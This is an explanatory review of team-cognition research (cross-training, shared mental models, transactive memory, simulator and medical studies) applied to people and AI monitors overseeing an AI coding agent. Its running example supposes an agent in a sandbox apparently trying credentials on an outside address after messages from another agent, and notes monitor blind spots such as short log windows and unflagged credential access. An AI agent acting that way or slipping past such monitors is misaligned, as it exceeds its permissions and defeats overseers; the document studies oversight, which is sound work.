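# Cross-training and shared mental models in oversight teams of people and AI

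## What cross-training and shared mental models are, and who is in an oversight team

Cross-training means teaching team members about one another's jobs in the hope that they will work better together. For example, a pilot learns what the navigator does, or a nurse learns what the anaesthetist watches for. Psychologists usually explain the hoped-for benefit through shared mental models, which are team members' compatible understandings of the task and of each person's part in it. Both ideas belong to research on teams that began with the military in the 1950s and 1960s. Paris, Salas and Cannon-Bowers, in *Teamwork in multi-person systems*, say that much of the impetus for this research came from conspicuous failures such as aircraft accidents.

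An oversight team consists of the people and automated monitors that together watch an AI system, interpret warnings and decide whether to intervene. When a confusing set of warnings arrives, the team has to work out the cause, and usually no single member has all the evidence. Researchers have long studied whether each member must understand the others' work to solve this kind of problem. They have mostly studied it in cockpits, hospitals, control rooms and military simulators, where there was no AI to oversee, so their findings apply only in part to oversight teams.

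### One alert, from monitor to incident lead

Suppose an AI coding agent is working overnight in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment with no open route to the internet. At 2 a.m. an alert comes from an automated monitor, which is software that reads a system's activity and flags what looks wrong. Such monitors range from fixed rules to language models. This one is a language model that reads the agent's log in short stretches, and the latest stretch contains forty blocked network requests within a minute. The monitor receives the agent's commands and their results, but not the maintenance calendar, which lists a software update that night, or the logs of the other agents running alongside.

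The alert goes to a reviewer, who decides which alerts are harmless and which to pass on. She has a suspicion score, a one-line reason and the log excerpt, and thirty more alerts are waiting. She knows about the update because updates have set off this alert before. She can't see anything the monitor didn't flag.

The timing bothers her slightly, so she sends the alert to a specialist, a security engineer who knows the sandbox. He can open the full records, and he finds that the agent opened a file of login credentials an hour earlier. Coding agents often do this, and the monitor raised no alert. He also finds new messages in a folder that several agents share. But he doesn't know how often the reviewer has closed this same alert in the past month, or that something about it bothered her tonight, because the form has no place to record that.

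The last member is the incident lead, who directs the response once the team treats an alert as an incident. The lead holds the decision rights, meaning the agreed authority to pause, stop or restart an activity. The lead sees a two-paragraph summary and the cost of stopping the work, but none of the raw logs. Hierarchy, meaning differences in rank or power among members, may also affect whose interpretation of the facts got into the summary. Real organisations divide this work differently, but it is hard to avoid losing some detail as people pass evidence up the hierarchy.

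By now the team has four facts: the blocked requests, the update, the opened credentials file and the messages. It does not yet have a diagnosis, which means working out what is causing a set of warning signs. The monitor's job is to notice the signs and the lead's is to act on them, but no one in particular in this chain is responsible for diagnosis.

These four may not be a team. Paris and colleagues quote a standard definition of a team as two or more people who interact "dynamically, interdependently, and adaptively" toward a goal they all value, each with a role to perform. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of the US scientific advisory body, gives a counter-example of people who each supply information to a superior officer and receive separate orders. A chain in which the reviewer fills in a form and never hears what became of it comes close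 to that counter-example.

Whether the monitor counts as a team member is also disputed. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to calling software a teammate because the word may lead users to expect things that designers can't deliver. He prefers "supertools" or "active appliances". The National Academies committee kept the metaphor, but required that the software have some autonomy and be capable of interdependence, and it denied that membership implies equal authority. By that test, a fixed rule that counts blocked requests is a tool, while a language model that selects which of ten thousand actions to report to a person is harder to classify as a tool.

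### Mental models, one person's and several people's

A mental model is a person's working picture of how something behaves, which the person uses to explain and predict it. The psychologist Kenneth Craik wrote of "small-scale models" of reality in 1943, and Philip Johnson-Laird turned the idea into a theory in the early 1980s. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (Andrews, Lilly and colleagues, 2022) reviews later work and describes a mental model as something held in long-term memory that a person can "run" to see what would happen next. Situation awareness, by contrast, is a person's grasp of what is going on right now. The reviewer's belief that updates cause blocked requests is part of her mental model, while her knowledge that an update is under way tonight is situation awareness. She could be right about the update but wrong that it is causing tonight's blocked requests.

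People get by with mental models that leave a lot out. Andrews and colleagues repeat an example from the design researcher Donald Norman, who noticed people pressing the clear button on a calculator many more times than necessary. The habit always works, so nothing corrects the belief behind it. A reviewer's rule that alerts on update nights are harmless might be a similar habit.

Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse (1993), in *Shared mental models in expert team decision making*, extended the idea from individuals to teams. They hypothesized that members with similar models of the task and of each other can predict what their teammates will need and do, and so act before anyone asks. They distinguished four kinds of content, each applied to the alert in the right-hand column below.

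| Model | What it covers | What the reviewer might know |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | The technical systems and how they work | The monitor reads the log in short stretches, so it can miss a slow build-up |
| Task | Procedures, possible outcomes and how to handle them | Misuse of credentials goes to security at once |
| Team members | Teammates' tendencies, beliefs and personalities | Tonight's specialist usually suspects a configuration fault first |
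| Team interaction | Roles, and who tells whom what, and how often | The lead reads the summary and little else, so any doubt has to go there |

Later writers often reduce the four to two, a model of the task and a model of the team.

"Shared" can mean "identical" or merely "compatible". Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, use the looser meaning: collaborators may know different things and may even disagree, provided they understand those differences well enough to coordinate. How similar a team's mental models need to be probably depends on its work. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) describe a spectrum from action teams, such as medical and military crews, whose members must anticipate one another and synchronise under time pressure, to knowledge teams, such as software designers and consultants. An oversight team works mostly like a knowledge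 team, reading and discussing, but sometimes has to work like an action team for an hour or so.

### Agreeing is different from being right

Similarity is how closely members' mental models agree with each other, and accuracy is how closely they agree with the facts or with an expert's model. Researchers commonly measure either one by having people rate how strongly pairs of concepts or events are related, then correlating the ratings.

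The four facts of the alert make six pairs. Suppose the reviewer, the specialist and an outside expert each rate every pair from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (very closely related).

| Pair of events | Reviewer | Specialist | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked requests and software update | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Blocked requests and credentials file | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Blocked requests and shared-folder messages | 1 | 2 | 7 |
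| Software update and credentials file | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Software update and shared-folder messages | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Credentials file and shared-folder messages | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The reviewer and the specialist both think the update broke some connections and forced the agent to log in again, which is why it opened the credentials file. They also think the update posted its usual notices in the shared folder. The expert agrees that the update blocked a few requests, but she thinks the agent had opened the credentials for ordinary work and that messages from another agent then gave it an outside address to try them on.

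The correlation between two sets of ratings $x$ and $y$ is

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \; \sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

where a bar marks a person's average rating. It runs from 1 (the same pattern) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the opposite pattern). All three people happen to use the numbers 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7 once each, so everyone's average is 4, everyone's squared deviations add up to 28, and the bottom of the fraction is always 28. For the reviewer and the specialist the top is

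$$(3)(2) + (-2)(-3) + (-3)(-2) + (2)(3) + (1)(1) + (-1)(-1) = 26$$

so their similarity is 26/28, or 0.93. The same sum gives −16 for the reviewer against the expert and −18 for the specialist against the expert. Their accuracies are therefore −0.57 and −0.64. The two members agree almost perfectly, and what they agree on runs roughly opposite to the expert's view.

This matters because the reviewer asked the specialist for a second opinion, and his matching answer presumably made them both more confident. If the expert spends an hour with the specialist and fully persuades him, the specialist's accuracy rises to 1, while his similarity to the reviewer falls from 0.93 to −0.57. Anyone who tracked only similarity would conclude that the hour had harmed the team, even though it created the only disagreement that could lead the team to examine the alert properly.

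Similar mental models are valuable in themselves when they concern a convention. Andrews and colleagues give the example of passing on the right in a hallway, where it hardly matters which side people choose as long as they all choose the same one. Severity labels for alerts are also conventions, but the cause of forty blocked requests is a matter of fact, so a team can agree on it and still be wrong.

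Measuring accuracy also has a weakness when it relies on an expert. Andrews and colleagues report that the computer scientist Catholijn Jonker and her co-authors distinguish accuracy measured against an ideal model of the system, which may be hard to derive, from accuracy measured against a trained person. With a new AI system, there may be nobody who has seen the failure before, in which case the expert's answers are partly guesses.

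### Three depths of cross-training

Cross-training has three levels. In positional clarification, members hear or read about another job. For example, the specialist spends half an hour telling the reviewers what he does with an alert. In positional modelling, they watch someone do the job, so a reviewer sits beside the specialist for a shift and sees which records he opens and where he hesitates. In positional rotation, they do the job themselves, so a reviewer works through real or simulated cases from the specialist's desk and makes the same kinds of mistakes the specialist makes.

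Cross-training is supposed to give members interpositional knowledge, or knowledge of positions other than their own. Deeper forms take more time, which is why Cooke, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues (2000) tested a shorter, conceptual version in *Improving Teams' Interpositional Knowledge Through Cross Training*. In an oversight team, alerts also go unread while the reviewer is training at another desk.

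In simulations by Marks, Sabella and colleagues, reported in *The impact of cross-training on team effectiveness*, cross-training helped members develop shared models of how the team interacts, but interaction is only one of the four kinds of content. After a week with the specialist, a reviewer can know exactly how he handles an alert and also have picked up his theory about updates.

### Who must know what

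Cross-training assumes that team members need overlapping knowledge of one another's tasks so that they can anticipate each other's needs. A reviewer who knows that the specialist will start with the network records can attach them. If she also knows that those records don't include her own past decisions, she can write those down for him. According to Paris and colleagues, shared models let members recognise each other's responsibilities and information needs, monitor each other's work and offer help unprompted. This reduces how much they need to talk, which helps most when time is short.

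It is hard to decide how much overlap to require between team members' mental models, and the basic hypothesis doesn't specify how much is enough. Andrews and colleagues, drawing on work by the psychologist Nancy Cooke, point out that in a fairly complex system it is unreasonable to expect any one member to have an accurate model of the whole task, which is why teams have specialists.

The social psychologist Daniel Wegner's work suggests an arrangement that requires less training, called transactive memory. A team divides knowledge among its members, and the members know who knows what. Wegner began with couples, in which one partner might keep track of birthdays and the other of the car, and each only has to remember whom to ask. He and two co-authors defined the idea in 1985, and Wegner (1987), in *Transactive Memory*, presented it as a contemporary analysis of the "group mind", an older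 notion in psychology. *Transactive Memory Systems* (2013) describes it as a group-level memory, made up of individual memories plus the communication by which people encode, store and retrieve what the group knows. On this view, the reviewer needs no training in network security, but she needs to know that the man on the night desk has it, and he needs to know that she remembers last month's alerts.

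Retrieval, however, starts with a question. A reviewer who is satisfied that the update explains everything won't ask one, even if she knows who could answer it. Members can also be confident but wrong about who knows what. Shared memory takes time to develop, too. Wegner, Ralph Erber and Paula Raymond observed in 1991 that close relationships normally foster shared memory schemes, and reviewers who rotate through night shifts with near-strangers have presumably had little chance to form one.

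Cooke herself later rejected an assumption common to both accounts, that a team's thinking consists of what its members know. In *Interactive team cognition*, Cooke, Gorman and colleagues (2013) propose that team cognition is an activity, that it is inseparable from its context, and that researchers should measure it at the level of the team. *Team Cognition as Interaction*, a short statement of the same theory, locates it in the interactions between members. If that is right, quizzing the reviewer and the specialist separately, away from their work, reveals rather little. Researchers would have to watch them during the alert to see whether the specialist asks the reviewer why she sent it on, and whether the lead's question reaches the person who could answer it.

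The interactive theory fits the alert well in one respect, since the reviewer's unease was lost at a hand-over, not forgotten. But interaction also depends on what each person knows, because the specialist can ask a good question only if he knows enough about the reviewer's work to find something odd in her account.

A manager with one day for training would use it differently depending on which of these views they hold. A manager who believes in overlap would have the reviewer and the specialist swap jobs. One who agrees with Wegner would have all the members tell each other what they know, what they don't, and whom they would call. One who agrees with Cooke might stage a mock incident and cut off the usual communication channel halfway through. This is a form of perturbation training, in which a trainer deliberately disrupts the team's usual way of coordinating so that it must find another.

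For routine alerts, knowing whom to ask is probably enough. The differences between the approaches matter when an alert looks routine but isn't. Someone then has to know enough about a colleague's work to doubt the familiar explanation, and has to tell a person who can act on that doubt. Overlapping knowledge affects the first step and interaction affects the second, and a team could easily have one without the other.

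### What a machine can share

So far the models have been in people's heads. A monitor has no head, and "sharing a model" with one can mean several things, which Lindley and colleagues keep apart: human mental models, machine representations, and observable compatibility of action. (When they write that an agent "understands" something, they mean the representations it maintains and the actions it produces, and make no claim about inner comprehension.)

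The most familiar part is the human's mental model. The reviewer has a picture of the monitor, including some idea of its error boundary, the conditions that separate the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. Andrews and colleagues point out that two people can adjust to each other until their expectations match, but when a machine's behaviour is fixed, only the person can adjust, and there is a correct set of expectations for her to adopt. This changes the earlier discussion of similarity, because similarity and accuracy are the same between her and the fixed parts of the monitor.

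It is less common for an AI system to have a model of the person using it. Andrews and colleagues note that a system built for one task generally makes no inferences about its users, and they survey techniques that could add this ability. A program can estimate a person's workload from how their performance slips on a simple side task. It can infer someone's goals from their choices, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. It can also record what a person has and hasn't had the chance to learn, so that a monitor might repeat a warning that the reviewer never opened. As of 2022, most such systems made little allowance for differences between individuals, so a monitor tuned to the average reviewer would be of limited help to a tired one.

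Judging compatibility of action requires less knowledge of the machine's internals. In a 2010 conceptual analysis that Andrews and colleagues discuss, Jonker and her colleagues defined the degree to which two team members share a model by how far their models produce the same answers to questions about the task and team. The definition is meant to cover both human and artificial members. For example, one could ask the reviewer whether the monitor will flag an agent that opens a credentials file during an update, then give the monitor such a log and compare the result with the reviewer's answer. The definition also helps identify a confusion that the review finds in some robotics research, which describes a shared mental model as something a single robot possesses, even though sharing is a relation between two parties and nobody can establish it by inspecting only one of them.

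When Andrews and colleagues wrote, no study had collected measurements from both the human and the AI members of a team, and no one had quantitatively linked any version of shared mental models for mixed teams to better performance. Part of the obstacle was that the AI systems they had in mind could not easily answer questionnaires or interview questions. A language model can now answer both, but its answers are only useful if they match what it does with the next log, so the behavioural check is still necessary.

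A pair that passes the check can still make the same mistake. If the monitor never flags an opened credentials file, and the reviewer expects this and thinks it sensible, their answers match and neither reports the file. Andrews and colleagues name four influences on any member's mental model: prior knowledge, the task environment, teammates and the system's designer. In an oversight team, the designer may influence both the monitor and the reviewers, since the engineers who write the monitor's instructions may well write the reviewers' training material too.

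## Simulator experiments on teams trained in one another's jobs

Learning a colleague's job should give team members compatible mental models. These should help them coordinate and back each other up (step in when a teammate is overloaded or about to make a mistake), which should improve the team's performance. In the 1990s and 2000s psychologists tested this reasoning on small teams, mostly of students, who flew simulated aircraft or watched simulated radar. The experimenters chose which teams received the training, so they could tell fairly well whether it caused an improvement. It is harder to test whether shared mental models improve coordination, because experimenters can't give a team a shared mental model directly.

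### Whether cross-training raises performance

Volpe, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues (1996), in *The Impact of Cross-Training on Team Functioning*, randomly assigned 80 male undergraduates to four conditions, which combined cross-training or none with a high or low workload. Cross-training improved the students' teamwork, communication and performance. The benefit did not depend on workload, although the researchers had predicted that it would.

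The lack of a workload effect fits poorly with the theory. If shared models save a team from having to talk, they should help most when the team has no time to talk. But eighty students across four conditions is a small sample for detecting such a difference, so a real effect may have gone undetected.

Cannon-Bowers, Salas and colleagues (1998) repeated and extended the work in *The impact of cross-training and workload on team functioning*, with 40 three-person teams on a simulated radar task. They used positional rotation, in which members do one another's jobs, and found it effective.

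An experiment with a simulated naval surveillance task was less favorable to cross-training. Three groups of teams completed three training sessions and then three exercises under time pressure. In the cross-trained group, each member spent one training session in each of the team's three positions. At the first exercise, the experimenters unexpectedly switched members' positions within these teams and within the teams of a second group, which had not been cross-trained. A control group had no cross-training and kept its positions.

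During training, the teams without cross-training improved faster, which makes sense, since their members practised one job instead of three. During the exercises, the cross-trained teams never reached the level of the controls. The reshuffle did significant immediate damage to the teams without cross-training, however, and none that the researchers could detect to the cross-trained ones. (The comparison with the controls is slightly unfair to cross-training, because the controls never had to change places.)

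When total training time is fixed, a cross-trained team gives up some skill at its normal jobs but copes better when people have to swap roles. That trade-off might suit an oversight team whose only security specialist may be ill or asleep. But filling in for the specialist is a different skill from working out with them why an agent made forty blocked requests.

### Inside the chain

Marks and colleagues studied the steps between cross-training and team performance in two experiments with computer simulations, one with 45 teams and one with 49. Participants rated how closely pairs of concepts were related, much as the reviewer and the specialist did in the alert example, and a program called Pathfinder turned the ratings into a score for how much members' models overlapped. Cross-training increased the overlap in both experiments. Coordination also mediated the relationship between shared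 models and performance, meaning roughly that teams with more similar models performed better because, or at least to the extent that, they coordinated better.

The experimenters decided who got cross-training, but not which teams would develop similar mental models or good coordination, so the causal role of those two factors is less certain. A team of three quick learners would probably have similar models, smooth coordination and a high score, and a mediation analysis can't easily distinguish that case from one in which the similar models caused the good coordination and high score.

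Marks and colleagues also found inconsistent results on how deep the training has to go to improve shared models. The uncertainty matters to managers because the options range from a half-hour talk to whole shifts in a teammate's job.

The most informative study of the chain is Sabella's (2000) doctoral dissertation, *The impact of cross-training on team processes and performance*. Sabella put 135 psychology undergraduates into 45 three-person teams, which flew a series of missions on a PC-based helicopter simulator. He compared two of the shallower kinds of cross-training, clarification and modelling, in more and less complex environments. Cross-training made the teams' mental models more similar and more accurate. He then tested whether similarity and accuracy each predicted what the teams did next.

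The accuracy of team members' mental models predicted how well they coordinated, but the similarity of those models did not. For example, two crew members might both believe that the third needs to know their altitude when he needs their fuel level, so they both keep sending him the wrong information.

In Sabella's results, teams that gave more and better backup performed better, as expected. Surprisingly, neither the similarity nor the accuracy of their mental models predicted how much backup they gave or how good it was. Shared mental models, which the theory uses to explain backup, apparently weren't what made members help each other. One possible explanation is that knowing a colleague's job isn't enough to tell you when he is struggling with it. For example, a reviewer may understand exactly what the specialist does with an alert but be unable to see how many alerts are in his queue.

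Sabella also expected the value of cross-training to vary with the complexity of the environment, but found no such interaction. Volpe and colleagues likewise failed to show that the benefit depends on how demanding the situation is. The evidence that cross-training is especially helpful in a crisis is therefore weaker than the evidence that it helps overall.

Sabella's dissertation may share data with the Marks paper, which he co-authored and whose first experiment also had 45 teams. If so, his results are a closer look at the same teams and not an independent replication. With only 45 teams, he could also have missed a modest effect of similarity.

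Separate research gives some support to his first step, the effect on accuracy. Dijkstra, Renden and colleagues (2021), in *Learning about stress from building, drilling and flying*, reviewed 15 studies of teams under stress outside medicine. One was a randomized experiment by Ellis and colleagues with 54 student teams, in which time pressure made mental models less accurate, while cross-training made them more accurate and reduced tension. In another, by Xu and colleagues with 36 student teams, positional rotation improved members' mood. These emotional effects suggest that cross-trained people may perform better partly because they are calmer and like the work more, regardless of their mental models.

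If teams mainly need accurate knowledge of one another's jobs, they might be able to learn it without time-consuming practice. Cooke and her co-authors tested this in *Improving Teams' Interpositional Knowledge Through Cross Training*, comparing full cross-training with a shorter conceptual version, which covered only knowledge about teamwork, and with two control conditions. Three-person teams flew two simulated helicopter missions, and the researchers measured results, teamwork, situation awareness, and knowledge of the task and the team. They found only weak support for the benefits of full cross-training.

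Only Marks and colleagues and Sabella followed the chain from one end to the other. The table sorts the results by link.

| Link | Who tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-training to mental models | Marks and colleagues; Sabella; Ellis and colleagues | Better models each time, but no consistent answer about the depth needed |
| Mental models to coordination | Marks and colleagues; Sabella | Positive for shared models in the Marks experiments; in Sabella's, positive for accuracy only |
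| Mental models to backup | Sabella | No relationship |
| Coordination or backup to performance | Marks and colleagues (coordination); Sabella (both) | Positive |
| Cross-training straight to performance | Volpe and colleagues; Cannon-Bowers and colleagues; the naval surveillance experiment; Cooke and her co-authors | Positive in the first two, a cost in the naval task except when members changed places, weak in the last |

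### Practising disruption instead of roles

Learning a colleague's job teaches people how the work is normally done. A novel crisis may disrupt the normal arrangement, so some researchers have tried to train teams directly to reorganize. In perturbation training, trainers restrict how team members can interact while they are still learning the task, for example by cutting off a pilot's communication with the navigator.

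Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen (2010), in *Training adaptive teams*, compared this method with cross-training and a more traditional procedural approach. They assigned 26 teams to the three kinds of training. Each team flew nine simulated drone missions, three of which were critical tests of how well it adapted to novel situations.

The perturbation-trained teams significantly outperformed the others in two of the three tests. The cross-trained teams had the highest average in the other test, and their shared knowledge of teamwork rose significantly. The procedurally trained teams adapted worst.

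Cross-training had the intended effect on the teams' knowledge, but those teams still lost two tests out of three. A lack of shared knowledge was evidently not their main problem. This fits the interactive theory of team cognition that Cooke and her colleagues set out three years later.

The experiment is small, though, with 26 teams divided into groups of eight or nine. In a simple comparison between two groups of that size, a difference must be about one standard deviation to be distinguishable from chance. The cross-trained teams' better result in one test may therefore be noise, and the experiment could have missed a real advantage for them elsewhere.

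Gorman and his co-authors attribute the advantage of perturbation training to teams' exposure to variable coordination, which the novel conditions in the later missions also demanded. That explanation is sensible, but it implies that the advantage should shrink when a crisis demands something else.

In one version of the 2 a.m. alert, the messaging system is down, the specialist can't be reached by the usual route, and the incident lead needs a decision in ten minutes. A team that has practised losing its communication channels should do well, even if it didn't foresee this particular failure, because its members have found ways around such failures before. Cross-training would help less, unless someone has to take over the specialist's job.

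In the other version, every channel works. The reviewer forwards the alert, the specialist answers, and they wrongly agree that the software update explains everything. Nothing has visibly broken, so the team has no cue to reorganise. A team that is very good at working around broken channels may only deliver the wrong explanation faster. Knowledge of roles is more likely to help, because a reviewer who knows that the specialist can't see her past decisions might realise that his agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

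A trainer could perhaps combine the two by disrupting the evidence and not just the channels. An exercise might hide the maintenance calendar, or plant a harmless explanation that happens to be false, and then see whether anyone notices. But this would be a different intervention from the one that Gorman and his co-authors tested, and their results don't tell us whether it would work. (Ramakrishnan, Zhang and Shah (2017) adapted perturbation training for teams of people and robots.)

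A related question is whether team members should know each other well. In *Outcomes of Shared Mental Models of Team Members in Cross Training* (2011), Espevik and colleagues randomly assigned 36 Norwegian naval officer cadets to 12 new tactical teams and compared these with 11 experienced teams, made up of 33 cadets who already knew one another. All the teams went through the same scenarios, first in cross-training and then in a high-intensity simulation.

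The seasoned teams performed better in both. They also gave each other more updates and confirmations, and more backup during cross-training. Espevik and colleagues conclude that shared mental models of team members carry over from one task to another and make cross-training more effective.

The design doesn't quite support that, because every team received the cross-training and there was no untrained group for comparison. The groups differed in shared history, which brings mental models of one's teammates but also practice, trust and friendship. Dijkstra and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as good but classified the study as a non-randomized trial, since researchers couldn't randomly assign cadets to have known each other for months.

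*Team coordination dynamics* (2010) reports nearly the opposite. Mixed teams whose members had not worked together for long adapted better when the experimenters put obstacles in their way. The two findings may be compatible. Familiar colleagues have efficient habits that help as long as they suit the situation, while near-strangers have fewer habits to unlearn. If that's right, the reviewers who rotate through night shifts with people they hardly know are at a disadvantage on an ordinary night, but not obviously on a very strange one. But nobody ran both comparisons on the same task, so this is a guess.

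### What the pooled studies add

The meta-analysis *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) pooled 65 studies covering 3,738 teams. Most of its data are correlations between what teams knew and how well they performed, regardless of how they gained that knowledge, so it bears on the steps from knowledge to performance and not on cross-training itself.

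Team cognition, which here includes both shared mental models and transactive memory, correlated 0.38 with team performance after a correction for imprecise measurement, so it accounts for about 14 per cent of the variation in performance between teams. The correlation was 0.44 when people judged the performance and 0.31 when researchers used objective measures such as a simulation score. The lower figure is probably safer, because judges who can see that a team gets on well may well rate its results generously.

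Their breakdown by type of knowledge is more useful here. "Team process" in the table means behaviour such as planning, coordinating and helping.

| Type of knowledge | Correlation with team process | With performance | With objective performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of mental models | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Accuracy of mental models | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Transactive memory, specialisation only | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
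| Transactive memory, broad scales | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Similarity and accuracy have almost equal correlations with performance, and practically identical ones with team process. This is evidence against reading too much into Sabella's contrast. The correlation with performance looks a little steadier for accuracy, where most of the true values should fall between 0.21 and 0.47, than for similarity, where the range is 0.05 to 0.54.

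The accuracy and similarity of team members' mental models can be expected to look alike in laboratory research, because the experimenter knows the right answer and usually teaches it to everyone. Members who learn the material become more accurate and more similar at the same time. Similarity no longer indicates accuracy when the team learns something false or when nobody knows the right answer yet, and these cases matter most in diagnosing a new failure of an AI system.

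Part of the apparent advantage of transactive memory (members' knowledge of who knows what) over shared models in predicting team performance comes from how researchers measure it. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus interpret the gap as a clear advantage for transactive memory. But the broad scales include questions about how well the team coordinates and how far members trust one another's knowledge, as well as about specialisation, so a correlation with coordination is not surprising. When researchers measured specialisation alone, its correlation with performance was 0.35, barely above the figures for shared models.

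The 2010 ranking also changed when newer studies were added. *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, 2017) found that transactive memory was still more strongly related to process, but shared mental models were now more strongly related to performance. A manager who had used the 2010 ranking to choose between a job swap and a session on who knows what would have had to revise that choice in 2017.

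Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues (2021), in *Conditioning team cognition*, analysed 107 studies and found that the strength of the relationship between team cognition and performance varied meaningfully with the composition of the team. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus had earlier predicted that shared models would matter most to the performance of action teams, such as combat crews, but found that the correlation was weakest for those teams, at 0.25, compared with 0.40 for teams that mainly make decisions and 0.52 for project teams. An oversight team spends most of its time reading and deciding, so this mildly supports the idea that its members need some shared understanding.

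The same data allow a rough check on the chain. If team cognition improved performance only by improving coordination and similar behaviour, its correlation with performance should equal the product of the two links. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus give 0.35 for cognition and process, and take 0.29 for process and performance from an earlier meta-analysis. The product is

$$0.35 \times 0.29 \approx 0.10$$

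and the correlation they actually observed was 0.38. Most of the relationship therefore doesn't pass through coordination as researchers usually measure it. Their regression points the same way: team cognition still predicted performance after they had accounted for behaviour and cohesion, and the three factors together explained 18.4 per cent of the variance, against 11.6 per cent without cognition.

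The missing part has at least three possible explanations, and correlations can't distinguish between them. Knowing more may help people do their own jobs better without changing how they coordinate. The measures of process may be too crude to detect the coordination that matters. Or success may produce the agreement, since a team that keeps winning has little reason to argue about how things work.

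Experiments on training avoid the last of these problems. In *The Effects of Team Training on Team Outcomes*, Delise, Gorman and colleagues (2010) combined 41 effects from 23 published studies of all kinds of team training, in settings from university laboratories to underground silver mines. (This is C. Allen Gorman, not the Gorman of the drone experiment.) They express each effect as *d*, the difference between two averages, such as those of trained and untrained teams, divided by the standard deviation. Overall *d* was 0.85, which means that the average trained team does better than about 80 per cent of untrained ones if scores follow a bell curve.

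| Outcome | Average effect (*d*) | Reported 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and mental models | 1.37 | 0.41 to 2.33 |
| Task skill, judged by people | 0.88 | 0.17 to 1.59 |
| Feelings about the team or training | 0.80 | 0.33 to 1.28 |
| Task skill, measured objectively | 0.76 | −0.03 to 1.56 |
| Teamwork skill | 0.64 | −0.01 to 1.30 |

Delise and colleagues found no significant difference between the types of outcome. The average effect is largest for knowledge and smallest for teamwork, as one would expect if people learn about each other's jobs more readily than they change how they work together, but the knowledge average comes from only six effects.

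Their confidence intervals mainly describe how much the benefit varies from study to study, because each one is the average plus or minus about two standard deviations of the effects themselves. A confidence interval would normally describe uncertainty about the average. An interval that dips just below zero therefore means that some programmes may do next to nothing for objective performance or teamwork, even though the typical one helps a good deal.

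Delise and colleagues' numbers don't independently confirm the cross-training experiments, because their pool includes the studies by Volpe, Cannon-Bowers, Marks and their co-authors. The numbers also don't separate the effect of cross-training from that of other methods. Longer training had no significantly larger effect than shorter training, but with so few studies, this is little more than a reason to try shorter training first.

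### How far a simulator is from an overnight alert

Jobs in an oversight team take longer to learn than those in the simulator experiments. In the naval experiment, members could change places without significant harm after one session per position. A reviewer won't become a security engineer after a week beside one, and that week has to be taken from other work. If cross-training slowed teams down even when the jobs were simple, it could slow an oversight team considerably more.

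The participants were also students or cadets, usually in teams of three that the experimenters had put together. Real oversight staff have habits, histories and bosses, so the results may not carry over to them. The pooled evidence on this point is somewhat reassuring. Delise and colleagues put the average effect at 0.76 in the field and 0.87 in the laboratory, and at 0.62 for existing teams and 0.92 for newly formed ones. Neither difference was significant, but only nine of the 41 effects came from the field, and the analysis covers team training in general, not cross-training alone.

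The bigger obstacle is what the researchers measured, typically simulation scores, targets destroyed, speed, accuracy, and how often members volunteered information or acknowledged a message. These measures suit tasks in which everyone knows what success looks like and the difficulty is in working together. Cooke and her co-authors came somewhat closer to measuring diagnosis by assessing situation awareness, but a team can know what is happening and still be wrong about why.

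The reviewer and the specialist from the 2 a.m. alert would do fairly well on most of these measures. She forwards the log promptly, he confirms that he has it, each knows what the other's job is, and within minutes they agree that the software update was the cause.

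## Medical and nuclear crews diagnosing an unclear emergency

In most of the cross-training experiments, the crew knew what the problem was and had to work together to deal with it. Other researchers have watched crews of physicians, nuclear operators or ambulance workers who had little time to find the cause of a problem from conflicting signs. None of these crews oversaw an AI, but their task was close to what an oversight team does when an alert doesn't make sense.

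### Physicians and a misleading patient

Tschan, Semmer and colleagues (2009), in *Explicit Reasoning, Confirmation Bias, and Illusory Transactive Memory*, gave 20 groups of physicians a simulated emergency in which some symptoms suggested the wrong diagnosis. *Human factors in resuscitation* (Hunziker, Tschan and colleagues, 2010), a review partly by the same researchers, describes the set-up. Each group had three hospital physicians, and the patient was a life-sized talking mannequin. The patient was in anaphylactic shock, a severe allergic reaction, from a dose of penicillin, but the patient's complaints suggested a tension pneumothorax, in which air trapped in the chest collapses a lung and presses on the heart.

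Listening with a stethoscope could have ruled out the wrong diagnosis, a collapsed lung. A collapsed lung makes little or no sound, so that side of the chest would have been quieter, but the researchers had programmed the mannequin to sound the same on both sides.

Six groups found the right diagnosis on their own, eight found it with help, and six missed it. In a version of the scenario without the misleading complaints, 17 of 20 groups recognised the shock. Most physicians in this position evidently know enough to diagnose it, so ignorance alone does not explain the low success rate in the misleading version.

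Tschan and colleagues expected groups to do better if they considered more information, reasoned more explicitly, and "talked to the room", or thought out loud without addressing anyone in particular. Explicit reasoning and talking to the room made a difference, but the amount of information had no detectable effect. Explicit reasoning meant relating pieces of information to one another instead of just announcing a diagnosis. For example, a physician might say that the patient's breathing is poor but both lungs sound normal, so a collapsed lung is unlikely.

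The researchers observed how the groups talked but did not assign them a way of talking. A group that suspected an allergy would have had more to explain, because it had to account for complaints that pointed elsewhere. So good reasoning may have led to the diagnosis, or an early suspicion of the right diagnosis may have led to more reasoning. Tschan and colleagues suggest training physicians in explicit reasoning, which would help separate these two explanations, but their experiment didn't include such training.

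Hunziker and colleagues tested training in how to talk during an emergency, though for a different problem. They randomly assigned 237 medical students to ten minutes of instruction in either leadership or technique. Four months later, the students with leadership instruction performed better in a simulated resuscitation. They had been taught to decide what to do, assign tasks, speak briefly and clearly, and make sure the team followed the standard procedure. That is good advice when everyone knows that the patient's heart has stopped, but it could be bad advice in the penicillin case, where a short, clear statement of the wrong diagnosis was part of the problem.

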